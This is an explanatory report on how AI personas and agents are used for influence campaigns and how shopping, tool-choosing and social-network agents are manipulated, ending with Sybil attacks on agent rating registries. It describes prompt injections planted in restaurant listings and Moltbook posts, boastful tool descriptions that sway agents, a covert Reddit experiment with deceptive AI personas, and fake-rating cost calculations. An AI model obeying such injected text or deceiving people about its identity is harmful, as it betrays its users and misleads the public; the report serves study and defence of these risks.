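Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of the material from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human operators could make only a limited number of posts and attempts, and that AI removes this limit. But the campaign seems to have lacked an audience rather than posts, so using AI to write more would help only if the personas could also attract followers.

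Results on that point vary enormously, as five of the networks that Meta removed show.

| Network | Accounts and pages removed | Followers on Facebook | Followers on Instagram | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, for hire | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| France and Spain, pro-Russian | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Iran, aimed at the US | 35 | not given | 79,400 | not given |
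| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 88 | not given | 500 | not given |
| Russia, "Burke Institute" | 24 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |

The invented institute had some of the most elaborate personas in Meta's report, yet its operators spent at least $16 on advertising for each follower. The Israeli and Iranian networks did far better at attracting followers, though some of those followers may also have been fake accounts.

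Fake personas can also attract followers without having much influence. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who called the Iranian network's engagement "meaningful but limited". The network wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, but none accepted. IntelEye's co-founder said its thousand accounts had little success engaging users. Agents selling ordinary services on iLands also struggled to find buyers. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, people talked with the AI for several minutes, but Hackenburg and colleagues question how many would do so outside a survey.

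Detection limits these campaigns as well. Every covert influence network in Meta's latest report used generative AI, and Meta says it still found them through their behaviour and technical traces, which are harder to disguise than writing. But Meta can count only the networks it caught, and it has an interest in presenting its defences as effective. It found the Burke Institute after a tip from OpenAI. Such tips will become rarer if operators switch to models they run on their own computers, as the September campaigns did.

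Some personas go unnoticed for a long time. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Over four months, 34 AI personas posted more than 1,500 comments, some under invented identities and many tailored to the apparent age, gender or politics of the user they were replying to. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers after it had ended. The fox8 bots also evaded bot-detection software. Menczer's team caught them only because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake.

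A small human audience doesn't always mean a campaign has failed. Schroeder and colleagues point to a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda", which copies articles across hundreds of websites that hardly anyone visits. They think it is aimed at the programs that collect text for training language models.

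## When the audience is another agent

The Pravda websites seem to target language models during training. Sellers can also reach a model later, when somebody asks an agent to choose a battery, a restaurant or a piece of software. The agent's choice then depends largely on text the sellers wrote.

### How an agent chooses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market in which every customer and every business has an agent. Suppose a customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants and gets a list, each with the description that the restaurant's agent supplied at registration. It then messages some of the restaurants to ask about prices and seating, receives offers and pays for one.

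The restaurant writes the menu that determines whether it appears in the search, the description that affects whether the agent contacts it, and the replies that are the only evidence that it has outdoor seating. A person could look at photographs or walk past, but the agent in this market has no independent way to check.

To study manipulation, Bansal and colleagues wrote restaurant descriptions with an invented Michelin listing, a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, or a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Other descriptions contained a *prompt injection*, text written so that a model will treat it as an instruction. One falsely stated that the description had ended and that a system rule required customers' agents to pick this restaurant. A person would see this as a strange advertisement, but a language model receives both its user's request and the seller's description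 as text and has to work out from context which to obey.

### One sentence in a tool description

Agents make a similar choice when they pick a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather, because they see only each tool's name, description and required inputs, all written by the developer. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a task and two identical tools, then added a sentence to one tool's description. They ran each task in both tool orders because order alone had a large effect. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never correctly used the second.

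The table shows how many times as often each model used the edited tool as the original.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective tool for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Agents should call it whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Both of the above | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Its developers actively maintain it | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| An example of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
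| Google developed it | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Both models responded to both additions, but more strongly to the first, which is a claim, than to the second, which is an instruction. A filter that removed instructions from tool descriptions would therefore leave the more effective half of the combined sentence. An example of how to use the tool, which could help a model, had far less effect than an unsupported boast.

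The effect extended beyond these two models. Across ten models, including o4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, agents correctly used a tool with an assertive description in 81.8% of cases and the same tool with a plain description in 7.3%. The gap was smaller when several kinds of edit were combined, with 56.3% for the edited version and 18.3% for the original.

Both tools worked equally well, so users lost nothing in these tests, but the results show how much an honest developer could lose to a boastful competitor by writing a modest description. The tests did not examine whether boasting could lead an agent to choose a worse tool.

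### What shopping agents reward

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page of eight products and asked them to choose one for a typical person. The researchers generated about 500 pages for each of eight types of product, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. Because the changes were random, the researchers could trace differences in the agents' choices to those changes.

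The table shows how often an agent would choose a product after one change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models counted paid placement against a product and favoured products that other people seemed to have endorsed. That is sensible if the rating and the badge are genuine. It also means a seller gains a lot by faking a tenth of a star, while the platform's disclosure of a paid placement hurts the seller a little.

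A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product at the bottom right. Telling agents to ignore position barely reduced this bias, and it persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. But the three models each favoured different columns, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A seller who tailors a listing to one model may have to start again after an update, and newer models may behave differently from those in the table.

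Allouah and colleagues also tested an agent on the seller's side. They gave it a product's features and every competitor's share of sales, and told it to rewrite the product's description without inventing features. After one rewrite, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The gains were uneven. Market share rose by between 9 and 23.6 points in six of the 24 combinations of product and buyer, and the rewrite made no statistically significant difference in the other 18.

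These gains required no change to the product, and the seller's agent was told to stay truthful. Buyers also benefited if the new description supplied a fact they needed. But if it only added phrases that made the buyer's model more likely to choose the product, customers got a different product for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. The experiment doesn't show which happened, and the gains might disappear if competitors rewrote their own descriptions.

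### Answering first

In the simulated restaurant market, sellers could also win by being quick. Bansal and colleagues measured each customer's gain as the value of the meal minus its price. They set the value at twice the average price, or at zero if the restaurant lacked anything the customer had asked for. If the average price is $10, a customer who pays $10 gains $10 from a suitable meal and loses $10 on an unsuitable one.

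When the market showed agents only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Longer lists from an ordinary search made the agents' choices worse. With 100 results instead of three, that gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them but did not make better choices.

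Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, which made speed matter 10 to 30 times as much as quality. A seller's agent can exploit this by replying first, without saying anything false. A dishonest seller could also register under dozens of names, both filling the list and sending the first few offers. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from long lists comes partly from their market's design, so a platform might reduce it by sending fewer, better matches or by holding all offers until a deadline.

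*BazaarBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to newer models. In its market, 100 agents running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini buy and sell people's belongings for 30 simulated days. The platform records each item's true condition and the agents' messages, so researchers can compare what a seller's agent wrote with what it was selling.

### A taste for machine-written text

Sellers may gain an advantage just by having a model write their descriptions. In an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description for each of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. Żatuchin reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them only 36% of the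 time.

Żatuchin tested whether models favour their own writing over other models' writing, using five models that each served as both writer and chooser. On products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' text over it 77.5% of the time. Żatuchin then tried all 120 ways of matching choosers to writers, treating each pair as the same model. The gap was at least as large in 29 of them, so chance could easily explain it. Across all three kinds of text, the gap was 1.9 percentage points, also within the range of chance. The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected a gap of five points.

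A seller can therefore use one machine-written description, which should appeal to every buyer's model. Human sellers who write their own descriptions could lose sales to worse products. But the models in this experiment, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are old, and the preference does not extend to every kind of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models judging literary style chose the AI's version about half the time when they did not know who wrote each version.

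In those literary judgements, models chose the AI's text 39.6% of the time when a label correctly identified it as AI-authored, and 62.7% when the label falsely credited a human. If this holds for sales pitches, an agent would do better with other agents by hiding that it is an AI. Tenner similarly reported that it got no credit from websites for declaring itself an AI.

Buyers' agents are also poor at spotting fake reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that models, like people, could not reliably tell AI-generated product reviews from real ones and tended to believe them. A shopping agent that reads every review may take in more false ones than a hurried person would.

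### How Moltbook works

On Moltbook, agents read one another's posts outside a laboratory. An agent's operator joins by installing a text file that contains instructions for using the site and adds Moltbook to the OpenClaw agent's *heartbeat*, a scheduled round of tasks. On each visit, the agent downloads Moltbook's latest instructions, reads some posts, and may comment, vote or write a post of its own. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses archived copies of these instructions to trace how they changed. On 5 February, for example, the suggested interval between visits dropped from four hours to 30 minutes.

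On Moltbook, agents vote posts up or down, authors collect "karma", and a "Hot" page is supposed to show popular recent posts. But Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that some posts stayed near the top for more than 17 days, so agents saw them on repeated visits and kept adding comments. A second upvote from the same agent cancelled its first. A post could therefore collect over 100,000 comments without a large audience or many votes.

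Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days. They argue that votes revealed nothing about quality, partly because longer posts and posts with links did not get many more votes. This is weak evidence, because length and links are poor measures of quality. Stronger evidence is that the account with the most karma, about 235,000, had written only four posts, and that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Commenting was an explicit step in the agents' checklist, while voting was only a suggestion, and agents mostly followed the checklist.

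### Shellraiser's 316,857 votes

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a post in which an account called Shellraiser declared itself king had 316,857 upvotes by the end of January. Four of the ten most upvoted posts named a cryptocurrency token in their titles, including one called $SHELLRAISER. Yet only 12,684 agents had written a post or started a community by then. Agents can vote without posting, but it is hard to believe that so many did.

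In *Moltbook*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concludes that Shellraiser's operator had found a way to inflate the count, and that a human had planned the whole campaign to promote the token. The token's quoted market value was $4.35 million, though Alexander doubted that figure too. Zerhoudi and colleagues' data cover the same days, but no post in them has more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook probably later corrected the counts or removed the posts.

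Shellraiser's campaign may have been aimed at humans, in which case it didn't need to persuade any agents. People were watching Moltbook closely and buying tokens named after its accounts, and they could conclude from a huge vote count that agents had chosen a leader.

Other promotion was easier to miss. An account called Eudaemon_0 became one of the best known on the site and campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents. Alexander found that the agent's human user had created the app it recommended. The agent may have promoted its user's app without being told to, or the user may have written the argument. Either way, readers would have wanted to know about the connection.

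### Agents, people and scripts

None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous, such as token promotion and an invented religion, began with an account that Li's timing test classified as autonomous. The share of promotional posts rose from 13% in the site's first days to 28% after the outage. Li infers that people with something to sell logged their agents back in fastest.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' results cast further doubt on the timing test. Of the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, which Li would read as a sign of human prompting. But their typical gaps were under four minutes, and one account acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than a person could prompt an agent. Many irregular accounts may therefore be scripts that post in bursts, without a person or a language model deciding each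 time. The four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data fit this description well.

It is also hard to count the people involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly every agent was linked to its own account on X and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had no biography and only a default picture, and Zenity found it easy to create more. For a time, an exposed database also let anyone post as any agent.

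*When Agents Talk*, by 10a Labs, examines what a visiting agent would read, regardless of who wrote it. A language model classified 228,684 posts from the first 17 days and labelled 18.28% as harmful. This included 12.88% labelled as manipulative, a category that covers flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. 10a Labs concedes that this category may be too broad. A further 1.48% were malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, and an expert reviewed these by hand.

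Much of the manipulation was meant to win votes. On 31 January two accounts, probably run by one person, published 7,179 posts in two campaigns, including 4,999 in one minute. The larger campaign repeated the slogan "Karma for Karma". In the other, the accounts hid fake system instructions in friendly greetings to get agents to upvote and follow the accounts. 10a Labs counted such posts but did not measure how many agents obeyed them.

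Ordinary conversation on Moltbook shows little sign of persuasion. Using a model trained to recognise arguments, Zerhoudi and colleagues found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. The MoltNet study did find that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, but the agents' operators could also see the votes and may have encouraged them to post more.

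### A thousand visits

A harmless campaign by two researchers at the security company Zenity gives stronger evidence that a post can make agents act. The researchers, named in The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato, wanted agents to open a link to a website that recorded each visitor's internet address.

They first tested their posts in private. They saved a copy of Moltbook's feed, replaced one post with their own, and showed the result to agents running on newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus). The agents mostly ignored crude prompt injections and skipped or downvoted anything that looked like spam. They responded better to stories that reported a finding ("I audited the Agent Mesh"), to open questions, and to posts about heartbeats and skills, which their own instructions also mentioned.

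On the live site, Moltbook limited new accounts to one post every two hours and suspended accounts that repeated themselves. So the researchers ran several accounts, generated a different version of the post each time, and had the accounts upvote one another. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers. In less than a week, the website recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. Some other accounts began publishing their own versions of the posts.

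Some of the internet addresses may have belonged to curious people or search engines rather than agents, since anyone can read Moltbook. Opening a link is also a much smaller step than buying something. Still, the private tests make it likely that many visitors were agents that had read a post and acted on it.

Cohen and Donato, however, chose the goal, designed the posts and arranged the votes themselves. They showed that a person posing as several agents can influence many real ones, but not that agents do this to each other on their own initiative. An agent's owner faces the same risk either way, but when a person planned the campaign, there is somebody to hold responsible.

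The fake votes may not have mattered. A post needed about 1,100 upvotes within a minute to reach the top of the "Hot" page, far more than the researchers could supply. Most agents must have found the posts in the list of newest ones, where each stayed visible for five to ten minutes.

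## How ratings are faked and what it costs

An average rating is usually much easier to raise than a post's position on Moltbook's "Hot" page, because the average is often based on only a handful of ratings.

### Why one rater can pass for many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is to stop one party from posing as several. People on a network see only identities, such as account names, not who is behind them. A trusted authority can certify that each identity belongs to a different party. Without such an authority, members can test newcomers themselves or accept those that existing members vouch for. Douceur proved that both methods fail in a large open system, except under unrealistic assumptions.

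A system might test newcomers directly by giving each one a puzzle that takes up nearly all of an ordinary computer's capacity. An attacker with 50 times as much computing power can solve 50 puzzles at once and pass for 50 newcomers. If the tests happen at different times, even an ordinary computer can pass for any number of newcomers by solving the puzzles one after another. Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much either. If each newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets ten false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

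An average rating has the same weakness, because it treats ten ratings as the experience of ten customers. Charging a fee for each rating works like the puzzle, by limiting how many fakes a seller can afford. But a seller earns money from a better average, while a customer usually gains nothing by leaving a review, so a fee would probably deter most honest customers before it was high enough to stop the seller.

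Douceur's argument shows that fake raters are possible, but whether they are worth paying for depends on how a marketplace collects ratings and combines them into a score.

### A public registry for agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and no single company controls. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026 and now runs on more than twenty networks. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) counts more than 550,000 agent identities registered on blockchains by October.

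The standard has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, and the Reputation Registry stores feedback. The Validation Registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, but its developers withdrew it for redesign. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell along with its ratings, so a customer may be looking at ratings that a previous owner earned.

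Anyone with a wallet (a blockchain account) can rate an agent. The reviewer submits a number and can add two labels, such as "quality" and "speed", and a link to a longer report that may include proof of payment. The registry rejects feedback only from the agent's owner and from wallets the owner has authorised to manage the agent. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) notes that reviewers need no deposit and can use a brand new wallet. An owner can therefore rate their own agent by creating another wallet.

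The original proposal for *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required the agent to authorise each reviewer when it accepted a job. A later draft from Ethereum kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible. A dishonest seller could have authorised its own fake customers. The rule would have stopped unauthorised reviewers from attacking a competitor's score, but it would also have let a seller keep out critics. The live version has neither the authorisation rule nor the score limit.

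The registry has no official score. It can calculate an average, but whoever requests it must choose which reviewers to include. Under the standard, other services are expected to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

### How many fakes it takes

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, so the ratings add up to *nm*. Somebody wants to move the mean to *t* with one more rating, *x*. The new mean is (*nm* + *x*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *t* gives

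*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

If an agent has 20 ratings with a mean of 80, a single new rating of 290 raises the mean to 90 (21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290). The live registry would accept that rating, since it allows numbers as large as 10³⁸, and it would also accept a huge negative number. The registry's most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that mean to zero.

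If ratings cannot exceed a cap *c*, the seller needs several top ratings. After *k* of them, the mean is (*nm* + *kc*)/(*n* + *k*), which reaches *t* when

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*c* − *t*), rounded up.

With a cap of 100, the same agent needs 20 × 10/10 = 20 fake ratings. They cost about 5 cents at the median fee on Base, a cheap blockchain connected to Ethereum. Ten times as many honest ratings would require ten times as many fakes, which would cost only 54 cents.

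Damaging a competitor can be even cheaper. An attacker needs only three zeros, which cost less than a cent, to lower the average of 20 ratings from 90 to below 80. A zero moves a high average more than a perfect score does because it is much further from that average.

The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is less sensitive to extreme ratings than the mean. If all 20 honest ratings are 80, a fake rating of 290 leaves the median at 80. The seller would need 20 fake ratings of 100 to raise it to 90, because the two middle values would then be 80 and 100. But this protection depends on how much customers disagree. If ten customers gave 60 and ten gave 100, the median is also 80, but a single fake rating of 100 raises it to 100.

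| Score | Honest ratings | Fakes needed to reach 90 | Cost on Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean without a cap | 20, with a mean of 80 | 1 | 0.3 cents |
| Mean with a cap of 100 | 20, with a mean of 80 | 20 | 5.4 cents |
| Median | 20 ratings of 80 | 20 | 5.4 cents |
| Median | 10 ratings of 60 and 10 of 100 | 1 | 0.3 cents |

Real agents have far fewer than 20 ratings. Rated agents averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. Whichever average the buyer uses, a seller can outnumber so few honest reviewers for less than 20 cents on Ethereum and for a few cents or less on Base and BNB Smart Chain.

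### What the registry contains

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on these three networks from launch until 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the files the records linked to and examined payments through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
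| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged for shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
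| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents offered nothing a customer could use. Xiong and colleagues call the agents in the second row live, but they checked only that the file listed a service, so the share that would have answered a customer may be lower. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, studied Ethereum until 9 June and found that about 95% of agents there had no reviewer. On Base, more than half of the agents had ratings, but 11,800 of those had no registration file, so it is unclear what their reviewers were rating.

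Few reviewers provided evidence that they had been customers. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for payments by Base reviewers that could have gone through x402, and found at least one for only 6.2% of the reviewers. The others may have paid in another way or used a free service, but it is unlikely that most of them did.

Manipulating ratings was also cheap compared with what agents had received in payments. Among agents whose scores seemed to use a 0–100 scale, the typical agent needed just one more perfect rating to bring its mean to at least 90. Base agents with traceable payments had received a median of 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of a rating. This doesn't show that faking was profitable, because past income doesn't measure the extra income a fake rating brings. But a seller who spends 5 cents on 20 fake ratings comes out ahead if they lead to one extra sale with a profit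 above 5 cents.

### Shared funding as evidence

A new wallet needs a little cryptocurrency to pay its first fee, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet, then who had funded that wallet, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, even across different networks, and flagged every reviewer in such a group.

Shared funding suggests, but doesn't prove, that one party controls several wallets. An exchange can send many unrelated customers their first cryptocurrency from a single wallet, and a company that sets up wallets for its users may fund them all. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but exchanges often use ordinary wallets, so this step may not exclude their transfers. They call the groups "candidate" campaigns when describing their method,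 but their abstract more confidently attributes "coordinated Sybil behavior" to the reviewers.

The test can miss fakes too. In the clearest case on Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, and each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one then stopped sending transactions. The money had passed through a smart contract, so the main test would not have linked these wallets by their shared source. Xiong and colleagues found them in a separate check.

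On Ethereum, removing flagged feedback lowered the scores of agents that still had other ratings by a median of 11 points. For agents that listed a service, the drop was 15.9 points. The flagged reviewers had raised the scores of agents that buyers might hire, which suggests that sellers were promoting themselves.

On BNB Smart Chain, by contrast, one group of 20 reviewers wrote about three quarters of all the feedback, and 73% of the group's scores were exactly 70. Removing flagged feedback there raised scores by a median of 9.1 points. A seller inventing customers would have little reason to give itself 70 when it could just as easily give itself 100. The group seems at least as likely to be an automated rating service or a test program as a seller's fake customers, though a buyer would still be wrong to count it as 20 independent customers.

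Reviews with proof of payment raise another doubt about the test. On Base, flagged reviewers submitted 713 of the 770 records that declared such proof (92.6%), the same share as for records without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that declared proof is meaningless because the registry never checks it. But they matched 669 of the 770 records to real payments, so at least 612 of the flagged records cited real payments. Sellers may have paid themselves, or reviewers may have copied details of other people's payments from the public ledger. Some reviewers may also have been genuine customers whose wallets happened to share a funder.

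Xiong and colleagues did not measure financial harm, so nobody knows how many buyers relied on these scores or lost money as a result. The records also cannot show whether a person or an agent decided to post a rating.

### What each repair would cost

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard but did not build or test them, and they leave the effect on new agents to later research. One change would hide agents that don't pass a standard check for being active. This would remove abandoned registrations with little burden on honest newcomers, but a dishonest owner could pass the check by putting up a valid file.

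Reviewers use the same field for star ratings, response times and even income in dollars. On Ethereum, scores labelled "review" had a median of 4 but went up to 100, apparently because some people rated out of 5 and others out of 100. Xiong and colleagues would fix the scale by giving each label a unit and a permitted range. That would block the rating of 290, but the seller could post 20 ratings of 100 instead. Most honest newcomers would benefit, because a customer's 5 out of 5 could no longer count as 5 out of 100, but those with an unusual service might find that none of the approved labels fits it.

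**Robust averages.** The registry could use a median, or a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest ratings, and limit how much each reviewer counts. The limit is worthwhile because one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times, but a seller could get around it by paying to fund many wallets. Xiong and colleagues would also give more weight to scores backed by many separate reviewers with evidence, which is sensible but puts a newcomer with two real customers at a disadvantage. A median can also hide occasional fraud. An agent with nine scores of 100 and a zero from a customer it cheated still has a median of 100.

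The registry could accept feedback only from reviewers who had paid the agent or completed a verified task with it. Singh considers a review with a payment receipt much stronger than a bare score. Requiring a receipt would exclude reviewers who have never paid anyone, but a seller can pay itself from a second wallet and lose only the fees. Twenty fake purchases at 10 cents each would move $2 between the seller's own wallets. A payment also doesn't show that the work was good.

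Honest newcomers often win their first customers with free samples, and those customers would have no receipt. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the job is finished, also causes a problem. Of the 669 payments that Xiong and colleagues traced, 668 went into one shared escrow account, so the payments alone did not show which agent eventually received the money. If the registry required direct payment to the agent, it would reject these reviews, yet buyers have most reason to use escrow with sellers they don't know. OB-David also worries that requiring verified interactions would drive away some of the few genuine participants.

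Reviewers could put down a deposit that they lose if somebody successfully disputes the rating. If the deposit is $5 and disputes catch one fake in ten, twenty fakes would cost the seller $10 on average, nearly 200 times as much as now. But the seller gets back the deposit on every fake that isn't caught, and somebody has to notice and challenge the fakes. A customer who paid $1 for a job has little reason to risk $5 on a review, particularly if the seller can dispute an honest complaint. New agents would probably miss out on more reviews than established ones, because their first jobs tend to be small.

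In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer describes a related system in which the selling agent deposits a stake before it accepts work and forfeits it to the customer if it fails. Three reviewers settle disputes by majority vote. This protects customers even if the agent's ratings are fake, provided that the seller doesn't control two of the reviewers. But an honest agent without savings would have trouble paying the deposit. A new iLands agent with a starting grant worth $3, for example, could not put down $20 to win a $20 job.

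Xiong and colleagues' other option is to give more weight to reviewers who have spent more. But a seller could fake $100 of business by sending the same $5 back and forth 20 times, limited only by the fees. In simulations, *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made manipulation more expensive by counting only payments connected to a buyer's existing trusted network. Faking ratings then cost 20% of the targeted buyers' total spending.

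**Limits per principal.** Xiong and colleagues would also cap the combined influence of all wallets that belong to one person or organisation. The registry could group wallets by shared funding and extend the ban on self-rating to every wallet in the owner's group. That would make the cheapest attacks harder, but a careful seller could fund each wallet from a different source or buy old wallets. The registry might also count a new seller's first 30 customers as one if they all got their wallets from the same company. Quicknode's website already gives less weight to reviewers whose wallets have little history, which also discounts honest customers who are new to the blockchain.

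Verified identities would be a better basis for the limit than funding, but checking them would require the trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary and that ERC-8004 was designed to avoid. Honest customers would also have to prove who they are before reviewing a $1 job. A seller could still pay real people for praise, as Amazon sellers did through private Facebook groups, and those reviewers would pass the identity check.

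## When the fear of losing a good name keeps an agent honest

Even if every rating in a marketplace came from a real customer, an agent could still escape its bad ratings by returning under a new name, a practice called whitewashing. Customers would therefore have reason to distrust every newcomer.

### Why newcomers pay their dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how a community can cope when members can take new names whenever they like. In their model, members meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Members can look up a name's whole history but cannot tell who is using it.

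If names are permanent, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round by cheating them in return. A cheat then gains an extra 1 now and loses 2 in the next round. If members can change names freely, the cheat escapes the punishment by returning as a newcomer. Established members can prevent this by cheating newcomers some of the time, whoever they are. Newcomers put up with it, and a cheat who changes names has to go through it again.

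Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues" and give examples from the early web. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. When collectors traded Magic cards online, the one without a reputation had to send their cards first.

Dues waste some of what a community could gain, because a pair produces 2 in total when both cooperate but only 1 when one cheats the other. If a tenth of the members are replaced each round, the average gain per member falls from 1 to about 0.95, and if a fifth are replaced, it falls to 0.89. A community could distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, but in a large community somebody cheats or makes a mistake almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that, with many members and occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more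 cooperation than dues do. An established name has to be worth clearly more than a new one, or members would cheat and return under a new name.

Making newcomers earn a reputation deters cheating only if earning one is hard, and a record that takes days to build, like Kai Gritun's on GitHub, requires very little effort.

### Fees and names that cannot be replaced

A marketplace could instead charge for every new name. If the fee is larger than the profit from cheating, customers can trust newcomers immediately. But the same fee hurts some members far more than others. Friedman and Resnick describe a community in which money matters a hundred times less to the rich members than to the poor ones, so any fee that deters the rich from cheating keeps the poor out. Agents differ at least as much in how much money matters to them. A $50 fee would exclude a new iLands agent relying on its starting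 grant but would hardly affect a company running a profitable scam.

Their preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, a name that an intermediary issues only once to each person in a community. People can still use ordinary names, but members distrust anyone who does, so honest people choose the permanent identifier.

The intermediary doesn't have to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method, a *blind signature*, to a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. A woman puts a letter stating her chosen name into the envelope and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. She can then show the letter to anyone to prove that the name is her only one.

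For agents, the intermediary would have to issue one name per operator, not one per agent. If a name applied only within one marketplace, an operator banned there could carry on in the next, but a single name for the whole internet would connect activities that people have good reasons to keep apart, such as running a business and attending an online support group.

### One honest period against one theft

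Gatta and colleagues ask when reputation alone can keep agents honest if their names aren't permanent. In their model, an agent decides in each period whether to do its work or take what customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new name.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | How good the agent's ratings are, from 0 to 1 |
| M | Maturity: how much evidence supports the ratings, from 0 to 1, with recent work counting most |
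| v(F, M) | The value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in one period |
| f | The share of that business an honest agent earns as fees |
| θ | The share a cheating agent can take |
| κS | The share it has to deposit as a stake |
| κR | The fixed cost of starting again after cheating |

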